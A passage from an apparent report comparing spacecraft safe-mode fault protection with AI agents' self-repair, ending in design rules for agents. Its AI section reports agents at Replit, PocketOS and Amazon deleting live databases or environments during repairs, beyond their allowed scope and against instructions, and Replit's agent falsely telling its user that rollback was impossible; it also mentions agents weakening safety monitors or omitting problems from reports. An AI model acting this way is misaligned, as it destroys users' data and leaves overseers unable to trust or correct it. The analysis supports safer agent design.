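If safe mode destroyed two spacecraft, it had to save at least three, or one for every 80 entries, to save more than it destroyed. That seems likely, but no database can record what would have happened without it. Some entries certainly saved nothing. For example, Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter entered safe mode in February 2009 because of a power spike that turned out to be a false reading, according to *Glitch Forces Mars Orbiter to Reboot Main Computer*.

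The count is also biased, this time in favour of safe mode. It leaves out cascades, in which one entry leads to another, and for landers it covers only the flight to Mars. The 21 spacecraft do not include Hitomi, Lewis, NEAR or Lunar Trailblazer. The figures therefore describe safe mode where it works best, on well-staffed missions with time to wait.

Even there, safe mode is becoming more disruptive. Electric engines produce so little thrust that they may have to run for months, and safe mode stops them. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019) calculates from Imken's data that a spacecraft has a 60% chance of entering safe mode within 200 days. On a one-year flight to Venus under constant thrust, two interruptions are more likely than none. Engineers now plan routes that can tolerate the lost thrust, and *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design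 with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) still uses Imken's curves to do so.

### New Horizons and Juno

On July 4, 2015, ten days before its only flyby of Pluto, New Horizons lost contact with Earth. Compressing images while storing the commands for the flyby had overloaded its main computer. The onboard software switched to the backup computer, entered safe mode and signaled Earth. Contact returned after about 80 minutes, and the probe resumed its science on July 7.

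A signal took about four and a half hours each way, so permission to switch computers would have arrived at least nine hours after the fault. The mission could have waited that long if the overloaded computer could still accept the command. The automatic switch removed that uncertainty. People then diagnosed the overload and rebuilt the flyby plan over the next three days.

Juno had much less time in April 2025. It entered safe mode about an hour before a close pass of Jupiter, and again 45 minutes after the pass. A round-trip signal to Earth takes more than an hour, so no help could have arrived before the closest approach. According to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*, each time the spacecraft restarted its computer, switched off nonessential equipment and pointed its antenna at Earth. It lost the rest of that flyby's observations. JPL was assessing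 its own spacecraft, but Juno could still send its data to Earth afterward.

### Clementine's unused watchdog

Clementine comes closest to testing what happens without an effective automatic response. The American probe mapped the Moon for two months in 1994 and then left for the asteroid Geographos. Ground controllers commanded its thrusters in routine operation, and the onboard computer could fire them only in emergencies.

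On May 7, the computer hit a floating-point exception, an arithmetic error such as dividing by zero. It had handled about 3,000 of these before. *Great Watchdogs* (Ganssle, 2004) describes how this time the telemetry turned to nonsense and then froze. The software had probably crashed and opened one or more thrusters.

Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes, but the computer did not respond. A hardware reset restarted it and closed the valves, but almost no fuel was left. Clementine was spinning at 80 turns per minute, according to NASA, and controllers had to cancel the asteroid flyby.

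The designers worried about runaway thrusters, so they wrote a time limit on firing. But the limit was part of the software that crashed, so it stopped working too. The processor also had a built-in watchdog timer, which the project left unused over the lead software designer's objections. A watchdog that restarted the computer after ten seconds would have cut a 20-minute firing by more than 99%.

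That assumes the watchdog would have run out. Crashed software sometimes keeps running, and it may keep resetting the timer by accident. Clementine's software team thought a simple watchdog might have missed this failure. Ganssle recommends a timer outside the processor, and describes a type that accepts a reset only within a narrow time window, which runaway code is unlikely to hit.

Clementine was still close enough for a signal to reach it within seconds, and the controllers knew the remedy because they had already used hardware resets about 16 times. But the telemetry was frozen, so they had no current reading of the thrusters and may not have known that the spacecraft was losing fuel every minute.

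Those 16 resets were also a warning that the software froze regularly. The National Academies suggested that the tight budget may have led to the loss.

Clementine's crashed computer could open the thrusters only because it had emergency control over them. Without that control, the fuel would have stayed in the tanks, so the case does not show that more automation is always safer. But once software can fire a thruster without human approval, something independent of that software has to be able to stop it.

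### The gyroscope that people switched off

SOHO, a solar observatory that ESA built and NASA operated, is about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, so its signals take about five seconds to arrive. Controllers lost contact with it on June 25, 1998. The joint investigation board found nothing wrong with the spacecraft itself and blamed errors on the ground (NASA/ESA, 1998).

SOHO kept one axis pointed at the Sun, and three gyroscopes measured its roll around that axis. In safe mode, gyro A controlled the roll, while gyro B raised an alarm if SOHO rolled too fast. Gyro C sent its measurements to the main control computer.

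Gyroscopes wear out, so the operations team changed a command script to stop gyro A after each calibration. Because safe mode needed gyro A, the script also had to enable a function that would restart the gyro automatically. The engineer who made the change did not know this and left out the command to enable that function. The script kept its old name, and nobody told ESA or the manufacturer, Matra Marconi Space, that it now did something different.

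An error in another script left gyro B on a setting that made its readings 20 times too high. At 23:16 UTC on June 24, these false readings put SOHO into safe mode. The team corrected gyro B's setting but did not notice that gyro A had stopped.

SOHO's safe mode was designed to last at least 48 hours. The team began the recovery after about two. The next step handed control to the computer, which used gyro A to measure the roll. As on Hitomi, the computer corrected for the gyroscope's bias, here by subtracting about 0.6 degrees per hour. The stopped gyroscope read zero, so the subtraction created a roll that was not happening. After 15 minutes the false error had grown to

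0.6 × (15/60) = 0.15 degrees

and the thrusters fired to remove it. That made SOHO roll for real. Gyro A still read zero, so the thrusters kept firing. Within a minute, gyro B detected the roll and triggered safe mode again.

Gyro B now measured a roll and gyro A measured none. An engineer from Matra Marconi Space and the operations team's mission manager decided that gyro B was faulty, and the team switched it off. Hakuto-R's software made the same mistake of rejecting a working sensor when it ignored its altimeter in 2023. The people operating SOHO had more evidence than that software did, because the thruster firings and the Sun sensor data did not fit a spacecraft that wasn't rolling. Standard procedure required a formal review before anyone declared a key component failed, but nobody convened one.

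The second recovery began 46 minutes after the second alarm. With gyro B off, the thrusters could speed up the roll without setting off an alarm. Eventually SOHO tilted more than five degrees away from the Sun, which triggered safe mode a third time. Safe mode could not steady the spacecraft without an accurate measurement of its roll. The last telemetry arrived at 04:43 UTC, less than five and a half hours after the first alarm.

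The board found that the team would have prevented the loss if they had checked, at any time in those hours, whether gyro A was spinning. Their script included an instruction to check. SOHO had also saved its last three sets of telemetry from before the alarm, and these would have shown that the gyroscope had stopped. The old control room could not display this telemetry conveniently, a problem someone had reported in 1994. A newer control room could, but the team moved out of it four minutes after the first alarm.

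The schedule caused most of the time pressure. The team had packed calibrations, manoeuvres and a software update into six days, with no spare time and no extra staff. During the emergency, the Matra Marconi engineer was also investigating why two simulators gave different results for an upcoming manoeuvre, and dealing with a scientist's request about an instrument. A hasty recovery in March had also set off a second safe mode but did no lasting harm, and the board thought this had made the team overconfident.

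Both the automatic systems and people made mistakes that night, but people were more to blame. The first alarm was false because of a human error in a script. The second was correct, but people disabled the sensor that had raised it. After both alarms, SOHO was still facing the Sun and had enough power.

### How SOHO came back

According to *SOHO's Recovery*, ESA and Matra Marconi Space had a team of experts working in the Netherlands within hours of the loss. If the controllers had left SOHO in its first safe mode, these experts could probably have joined them with more than a day to spare. This is not certain because of the stopped gyroscope, but the board found no sign of unusual motion until the recovery began.

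ESA expected sunlight to return to SOHO's solar panels within weeks as the spacecraft moved around the Sun. The same effect may later have revived STEREO-B. Radar located SOHO in July, and brief signals followed in early August, as Hellemans reported in The Independent. The team recharged the batteries, thawed the frozen fuel, and on September 16 turned the spacecraft back to face the Sun, which ESA's *SOHO pointing at the Sun again* (1998) calls the attitude recovery.

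By December all the instruments were on, but SOHO no longer had a spare roll gyroscope. ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998) warned that this would make future recoveries riskier. SOHO was still observing the Sun more than 25 years later. No onboard rule could have planned that rescue. The people who carried it out had weeks to work and specialists to consult, and the controllers could have had much the same in June.

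### Time, data and practice

Other teams have used the time that safe mode gives them. In 2009, Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's computer kept restarting or switching to its backup. While studying these events, engineers discovered that two more restarts, close together and in a certain pattern, could endanger the orbiter. They kept it in safe mode while they developed extra protection (JPL, *Preventive Care Continues; Science on Hold*, 2009). By late October it had been there for nine weeks (Lakdawalla, 2009). SOHO's team, by contrast, had used about two of the 48 hours it had.

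Controllers who have rehearsed a procedure can avoid a long investigation. When the Mars Odyssey orbiter entered safe mode in late 2009, its controllers recognised a memory error they had seen the year before. *Another Mars Orbiter Goes Into Safe Mode* quotes the project manager, Philip Varghese, as saying they had a "known and tested path" back to normal operations.

| Case | Time people had | Data they had | Procedure | Result |
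|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1985 | Seconds | Live sensor readings | A standard call to the crew | Reached orbit |
| Clementine, 1994 | Up to 20 minutes | Frozen telemetry | Hardware reset, used too late | Fuel lost |
| SOHO, 1998 | Over five hours, and perhaps 48 | Correct readings, misjudged or not viewed | Written checks, skipped | Lost for months |
| Mars Odyssey, 2009 | Days | A familiar memory error | Tested | Recovered |
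| Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, 2009 | Months | Records of four similar events | None, so engineers developed one | Recovered |
| Hitomi, 2016 | About four hours | Telemetry that nobody monitored | Not properly communicated | Broke up |

Whether people made the right decision depended on more than how much time they had. Jenny Howard had live data and a simple action to take, and she made the right decision about Challenger's sensors in seconds. SOHO's controllers had hours available and made the wrong one. Starliner's controllers also had live data when they tested the disabled thrusters in 2024, and they restored four of the five. There were also hours to respond on Lewis, but nobody was in the control room.

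These cases can't show whether people or software make better decisions overall, because software handles the routine alarms and people tend to get the difficult ones. But a rough calculation can show when it makes sense to require human approval for a response.

Take the earlier monitor, whose alarms were real only 3% of the time and whose safe mode cost three days of science. Suppose people block 90% of the responses to false alarms, but also wrongly block 10% of the responses to real faults. Blocking the false ones saves an average of

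0.97 × 0.9 × 3 ≈ 2.6 days per alarm

Blocking responses to real faults loses 0.03 × 0.1, or 0.003, of whatever the response would have saved. Human approval is therefore worthwhile unless the response to a real fault would save more than about 870 days of science. If approval always comes too late to help with a real fault, the loss is ten times larger and the limit drops to about 87 days, so approval is worthwhile only for minor faults.

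Human approval would have come far too late for Schiaparelli. The lander released its parachute early, only 86 seconds after opening it, which is less than half the time a signal takes to reach Earth. Requiring approval would also have blocked the correct responses, so the lander would have crashed anyway. Mars Polar Lander's engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, too soon for even a pilot on board to approve the shutdown.

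People could have helped Hitomi only by looking at its telemetry earlier. If the software had needed permission to switch to thrusters, controllers would probably have given it, because thrusters were the planned response and nobody knew about the faulty table.

Mars Global Surveyor's controllers had the same problem. Dolly Perkins, who chaired the board, told Scientific American that nothing obvious between June and November would have led anyone to discover the bad memory settings. But she also said that nobody had been required to double-check the commands or test their effect before sending them.

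On Hitomi, Mars Global Surveyor and SOHO, a check by a second person would have been most useful when someone changed the settings or scripts that fault protection relied on. On Hitomi and Mars Global Surveyor, this happened weeks or months before the emergency, so neither signal delay nor a draining battery would have limited the time for review. A reviewer could have compared the change with what it was meant to do and run it in a simulator.

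## Do AI agents make matters worse when they try to repair their own errors?

Sometimes they do. AI agents fix many of their own mistakes, but in 2025 and 2026 some deleted live data during what began as routine work. Spacecraft engineers choose each automatic response before launch and can test it, whereas an AI agent usually works out its repair on the spot, so nobody reviews it before it runs.

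### From an error message to a repair

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model receives a goal and a record of everything that has happened so far. It writes an action, such as a command, and other software runs it and adds the result to the record. The model then uses the longer record to choose its next action.

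Suppose an agent is updating a company's booking page and a command fails with the message "access denied". The agent first has to notice the error, which is easy here but much harder when a command does the wrong thing without producing an error message. Then it has to work out why access was denied. The password may have expired, the agent may be connected to the wrong server, or the owner may have blocked access on purpose. Next it chooses a repair, such as asking for a new password, trying another account, or deleting the server's settings and starting again. Finally, it judges whether the repair worked.

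Spacecraft software, its designers and people on the ground share the work of diagnosing a fault, choosing a repair and checking the result. In an agent, one model often does all three. If it wrongly concludes that it is connected to a test server, deleting the server's data looks safe, and the deletion then looks like a success. Hitomi had the same weakness. Its software calculated the Sun's direction from the spacecraft's attitude estimate, which was wrong, so the calculation could not reveal the error.

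### Replit's empty queries

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

The original error was that some database queries came back empty, and the agent responded by running commands that destroyed the data. It could do this because development and live use shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model, and Replit's platform had no way to enforce it.

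Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking" at the empty queries. A language model writes an explanation like this after the event, and the explanation may not describe what produced the command. The empty queries could plausibly have led to the deletion, but the evidence is weak.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier recorded state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's later post that the rollback had worked. SaaStr calls the false claim a deception but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks, so it may simply have been wrong. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback covers database changes. If Lemkin had accepted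 the agent's answer, he would have permanently lost data that was recoverable.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and the company began to separate development databases from live ones. Replit now describes this separation in its documentation.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

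The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, it encountered login details that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it took from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. The volume held the live database, and deleting the volume also removed the usual backups.

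When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless asked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot. Railway's engineers have confirmed the most important ones, except for the agent's reason, which is known only from its own account. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* says that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume.

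Crane and Railway disagree about the permissions. Crane writes that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, but acknowledges that Railway's token page did not make it obvious which to choose. They agree that a deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect immediately. According to Abdelwahab, customers who deleted something on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface.

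Crane also believed that the newest usable backup was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings. Railway, which keeps separate backups for disasters, later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

The rule for deciding when to act on an alarm also applies here. Suppose that stopping to ask Crane would have cost an hour of work, and that deleting a live database costs 1,000 hours. If p is the probability that the volume was used only for testing, the deletion saves p × 1 hour on average and costs (1 − p) × 1,000 hours. It is worth the risk only if

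p > 1,000 / 1,001 ≈ 99.9%

A guess was far from enough to justify the repair, even if it was probably right. The original error was minor and the repair was irreversible, so the agent had little to gain from acting without asking.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

The third case is less clear. In mid-December 2025, a system that Amazon's cloud customers used to explore their costs went down for 13 hours. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make certain changes. Kiro reportedly decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The original problem isn't public, so Kiro may not have been repairing an error at all. It is also not known what Kiro reported afterwards.

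Kiro normally needs approval from two people before putting a change into effect. In this case it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which were broader than expected, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*.

Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It says the event was brief and affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and it rejects the newspaper's report of a second AI-related outage as entirely false. It also argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem with the same access. That is a fair point, but the permissions explain only why Kiro could delete the environment, and Amazon's rebuttal does not address why Kiro would have chosen to do so. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live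 systems.

In all three incidents, the agent had more access than its task required, and at Replit and PocketOS it had been given written instructions that should have stopped it. The incidents show that an agent's repair can do serious damage, but not how often this happens. News reports cover deleted databases but not successful login fixes, and nobody has published a count of all the repairs that agents attempt.

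### Models that miss their own mistakes

Experiments can measure how often self-correction works, at least for simple tasks. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues studied models that reviewed their own answers without outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) that the models frequently failed to improve. Some gains in other studies had depended on feedback based on the correct answers, which an agent at work does not have.

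One reason is that models often don't react to an error in their own writing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 language models the same errors in two ways. Sometimes the error was in the user's message, and sometimes Tsui planted it in the model's own unfinished reply. The problems ranged from trivial questions to mathematics with many steps. For each model, Tsui calculated

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

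On average, models reached the right answer 64.5% less often when an error appeared in their own reply than when the user made the same error. With a drop of that size, a model that was right 80% of the time after the user's error would be right only about 28% of the time when the error was in its own reply.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already had the knowledge they needed to correct it. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Further training on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced one model's blind spot by 76%.

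Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure probably overstates the problem for agents that use them. Tsui also cautions that the figure comes from planted errors and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in real use. In another test, Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, and may not have known how to fix the rest.

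### When a second look does harm

Finding more errors doesn't help if the model also changes correct answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both effects in 29 models, using yes-or-no reading questions, school mathematics, and questions about cause and effect. Each model answered and then revised its answer with no new information. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 for the reading questions.

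| Model and task | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 40 of 2,807 | 96 of 463 | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 159 of 2,921 | 122 of 349 | −1.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 44 of 230 | 381 of 1,089 | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mathematics | 44 of 1,049 | 130 of 270 | +6.5 points |

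Llama-3.1-70B repaired more than a third of its wrong answers to reading questions and spoiled only about one in 18 of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with so many more right answers than wrong ones that it spoiled more than it repaired.

Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that a revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy changes by

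(1 − a)r − ah

Suppose a model corrects 40% of its wrong answers when it revises, but also makes 5% of its right answers wrong. Revision then raises its accuracy by 17.5 points if half its answers were right at first, but lowers it by 2.75 points if 95% were. For the same reason, most alarms on a healthy spacecraft are false. As a model gets better, it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil, so its revisions have to become more selective to avoid lowering its accuracy.

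Telling a model to be more self-critical can make this worse. Zhang tried five instructions for revising the reading answers on 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. The instructions that pushed hardest for a change spoiled more additional answers than they repaired. Zhang did not use the same procedure for every model and task, so the count of 39 out of 82 is only a rough guide. The tests also used single questions, so they don't measure the harm an agent's errors can do beyond lowering a score.

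### What an outside check adds

An agent can decide whether to keep a repair by running a test suite, a set of automatic tests that programmers often use to check a program. Suppose the model in the last example gets 95% of its answers right at first and goes back to its original answer whenever a test rejects the revision. If the test rejects 90% of the answers the model spoils and never rejects a correct one, the harm falls from 4.75 percentage points to about 0.5. Revision then raises accuracy by about 1.5 points instead of lowering it by 2.75.

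Even without outside help, revision works better when answers are easy to check. Stav and colleagues tested five models on several tasks, including a logic puzzle that requires finding a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a long list of conditions. The values are hard to find but easy to check against the list. Revision removed about 66% of the errors on these puzzles and changed at most 2.1% of any model's answers from right to wrong.

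The effect of revision on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers depended on the task. On the logic puzzles, revision corrected 17.9% of all answers and made no right answers wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected 12.75% of all answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. In a word game with no single right answer, the model changed its first choice in about 99% of turns and scored lower than before.

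Agents often have more outside information than the models in these experiments. For example, they can read a command's error message or check whether a file exists. The poor results for unaided revision may therefore understate how well agents that write and test code can repair their own errors.

But a test detects only the problems it checks for. At PocketOS, a test that checked whether the login worked could have passed even though the live database was gone. To detect that damage, the test would have had to check a system the agent was not supposed to touch.

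### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's task can take hundreds of steps, and before each step the agent reads a record that includes its earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether these old mistakes cause new ones. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one word from the list and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning, but even the best model tested made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

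Small error rates add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake:

0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5

In the experiment, though, the accuracy of each step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, the model was less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the history alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history.

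Larger models were just as vulnerable to their past errors as smaller ones, but reasoning models were not. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could still count correctly when adding one each time, under conditions where they failed to keep a correct running total.

A cascade can also start with a repair that seems to have worked. *From Language to Action* (2026) describes language models that controlled a robot and made new plans after failed actions, usually without human help. One such failure was trying to pick up an object while already holding one. But sometimes a model made up a fact during the recovery and carried on as if it had recovered, which led to other failures. The study doesn't report how many times this happened.

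### How often do agents recover?

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this in realistic work. The researchers collected 1,259 records of agents using websites, documents and spreadsheets, and found 1,403 errors in them. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors (52%) without help.

Recoveries took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one took 78. On the tasks where every model made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 44%, so newer models seem to recover better. Two AI models labelled the errors first, and three researchers then checked every label, but seeing the models' answers may have influenced the researchers.

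Agents sometimes failed a task even after recovering from their errors. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. The partial-recovery group probably contains harder tasks, because a task needs at least two errors to be included, so its low completion rate doesn't show that partial recovery is useless.

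After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5% of those of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked before. The difference could also arise because some types of error are easier to fix, even if agents learned nothing from the first recovery.

The study does not report how many repairs caused new damage. An error counts as recovered once the error or the obstacle it created is gone, so a repair that removed the obstacle but deleted something unrelated could count as a success. The 52% recovery rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent's repairs do harm.

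Duan and colleagues also tried to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. Their method identified 59% to 75% of the errors the agent would fail to fix, depending on the model. If the agent asked for help only when this method predicted failure, it would continue without help after at least a quarter of the errors it couldn't fix.

### Evidence discounted and obstacles left out

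An agent's repair can also go wrong because the agent keeps relying on a false assumption about its environment. Suppose engineers tell an agent that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. The agent might discount live data, much as Hakuto-R's software rejected readings from a working altimeter.

In this example, people gave the agent the false information, but that doesn't make its repairs any safer. As long as it believes that nothing around it is real, a destructive repair will look harmless. The PocketOS agent may have made a similar mistake when it guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment.

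People can catch a bad repair only if they know something went wrong. If the agent has treated a safety monitor as an obstacle and weakened it, or leaves a problem out of its report, they may not find out.

A missing file is a small problem if the agent reports it, because someone can supply the file. If the agent works around the gap and doesn't report it, the user may accept the result as complete. The IMAGE satellite's power switch probably failed in a similar way in 2005, when it cut power to the radio but still registered as on. The onboard software could have restored the power, but it received no sign of a fault.

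## Which design rules follow for AI agents that correct themselves, and where does the comparison fail?

The spacecraft losses suggest eight design rules. Engineers already apply most of them to spacecraft, and all eight can be adapted for AI agents. Experiments so far give the most support to the rule of undoing a repair that made things worse. But agents differ from spacecraft in important ways. They improvise their repairs, can usually reach a person within seconds, and may change things they have no right to touch.

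### Confirm a fault with an independent source

Hitomi's check on the Sun's direction failed because it relied on the same wrong attitude estimate as the rest of the software. JPL's 1995 practice recommends direct measurements over calculated ones. It also requires independent detections to agree before any response that would cut the link to Earth, swap hardware irreversibly, use a lot of fuel or another consumable, or cancel a critical sequence.

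For an agent, the equivalent list would include deleting or overwriting data, spending money and sending messages. Suppose an agent concludes from a file name that it is working on a test server. Before it wipes the server, it should check the hosting company's system to see whether customers are using it. A second AI model that reads the same file name is not an independent source, because the name can mislead both models.

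### Treat missing or extreme readings as unknown

When Schiaparelli's sensor saturated, the software carried on with a wrong number. On Mars Observer, saturation could have blocked the response altogether. NASA lost contact with the spacecraft in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. NASA's *Mars Observer Inappropriate Fault Protection Response Following Contingency Mode Entry* (1994) describes simulations of a propellant leak, one suspected cause. The leak would have turned the spacecraft too fast for its gyroscopes to measure, and could have cut off its transmissions. Fault protection would then have blocked every attempt to shed momentum, so the spacecraft could not have steadied itself.

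Nobody knows whether this happened, so Mars Observer does not count as a self-inflicted loss. But NASA concluded that fault protection must act properly whatever state the spacecraft is in, so an unknown state needs its own planned response.

To an agent, a query that found no records can look the same as one that timed out or one that the agent had no permission to run. The query tool should label these three cases differently, and the agent should only read data until it knows which one occurred. In 2025, Replit's agent responded to empty queries by running destructive commands.

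### Prefer responses that someone can reverse

Schiaparelli could not reattach its parachute after releasing it, and PocketOS's agent chose a deletion that took effect at once. JPL wants designers to provide several levels of response where possible and have the software run the mildest first. NASA's fault management handbook warns that during a burn to enter orbit, an automatic response must not cause an irreversible loss if the original failure was recoverable in time.

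An agent can disable an account before deleting it, or move a file to a backup folder instead of erasing it. If no reversible repair exists, it can often isolate the fault, for example by cutting a faulty program's access to the database and leaving the program for a person to examine. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, where recovery is impossible, isolation has to be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

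Doing nothing should also be an option. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, argue that in computer operations a wrong repair often does more harm than no repair. Their method rates each possible action on three risks: how much of the system it could affect, how hard it would be to reverse, and how uncertain the diagnosis is. It then learns from records of past incidents to repair as much as possible while keeping the expected rate of false repairs under a set limit.

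### Keep the channel to people open

An error in fault protection reportedly kept Otter 24C's radio off. JPL requires that a spacecraft in safe mode remain able to receive commands over the long term. NASA warns designers not to treat mission operators as outside the system, since they often carry out part of the response to a fault.

An agent making a repair should never change its own logs, alerts, permissions or stop control. The stop control should run on a separate system, with login details that the agent doesn't have. The agent's messages also need a route that the repair can't break. For example, an agent repairing a company's email server should not rely on email to report a failed repair.

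### Limit retries

After Spirit recovered from its restart loop, engineers made its software switch to a reduced mode after repeated restarts. An agent needs a similar restart counter, which should be stored outside the model's own record because a restart or a shortened record could otherwise reset it to zero.

Choosing the limit is hard. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test of agents that repair cloud services, describes two runs in which the correct repair was to return a service to its previous version. One agent did so three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. In the other run, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found the right service but then tried two ineffective changes and a patch that the system's policy checks rejected. It reached the correct repair two minutes before the test removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect.

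A limit of three attempts would have stopped the second agent just before it tried the right repair. The agent should therefore pass the problem to a person when it reaches its limit, along with a list of what it has tried. A time limit is useful too, since three slow attempts can waste more time in an emergency than ten quick ones.

### Match the response to the phase of the task

NEAR's software aborted a burn because of an ordinary jolt. NASA's handbook recommends different responses for different phases of a mission. A coasting spacecraft should enter safe mode when it meets a fault its designers did not plan for. A spacecraft approaching another should back off to a safe distance, where it may be able to try again. During a landing, all the protection has to be on board and automatic.

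An agent that is only reading files can stop at any moment. An agent that is halfway through moving records between systems should finish or undo the current step before stopping, because stopping at once could leave some records in both systems or in neither. An agent can't undo an email it has sent, so it has to send a correction. The plan for a task should mark the points where stopping is safe.

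Monitors may also need different limits just after a repair. JPL allows a fault response to relax these limits because a recovering spacecraft may not behave normally. A database that has just restarted can be slow for a few minutes, and an agent that treats this as a new fault may restart it again.

### Test the recovery path on the real configuration

NASA's *Mars Observer Attitude Control Fault Protection* (1994) reports that engineers never tested the probe's fault protection software on the flight spacecraft before launch. Most of the software managed individual backup units, and nobody had designed it from the top down around the needs of the whole spacecraft. NASA recommended always testing fault protection on the flight spacecraft. It also advised using thrusters to correct large attitude errors, though the Hitomi mission later showed that this depends on correct thruster settings.

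McDonald and Lightsey, in *Fault Management in Small Satellites*, describe a much fuller test campaign for Lunar Flashlight, a small NASA probe. Engineers tested its fault protection on the flight unit, on a separate testbed, and in a vacuum chamber at high and low temperatures. They checked the persistence settings and whether faults cleared properly. The operations team ran the tests itself, and the results shaped the procedures it planned to use in flight.

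Designs borrowed from an earlier mission need new tests, as Lewis showed. Spare hardware for testing also remains useful after launch. According to NASA's handbook, Voyager 2 recovered from two faults in flight that could have ended its mission because engineers could test solutions on spare hardware.

With a newer method, engineers look for gaps before building the spacecraft. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions*, published in August 2026, explains that engineers often add fault management only after designing the normal system, which makes it a "bandage". NASA funded Qualtech Systems to change this and to try its method on HelioSwarm, a planned group of nine satellites that will study the solar wind.

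The team described HelioSwarm's parts and requirements in a standard modelling language. Qualtech's software turned this description into a model of how the parts could fail. It then used the model to generate tables of failures and their effects, as well as fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The software also recommended where to put sensors. The demonstration used an early design, and NASA does not report whether it found problems that an ordinary review would have missed. A model like this also can't reveal a failure that depends on something its builders left out.

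A company could build a similar map for an agent, listing every tool and login the agent can reach and what each could damage. The list should come from the live settings, because people may be wrong about them. At PocketOS, such a map would have shown that a token created to manage web addresses could also delete the database.

Engineers should deliberately cause faults in a copy of the system where the agent has its real tools and permissions. The tests should include restoring a backup, not just confirming that one exists. Engineers should repeat them whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions change, because a new model may choose a different repair for the same fault even if nobody has edited the recovery software.

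### Report what the agent detected and did

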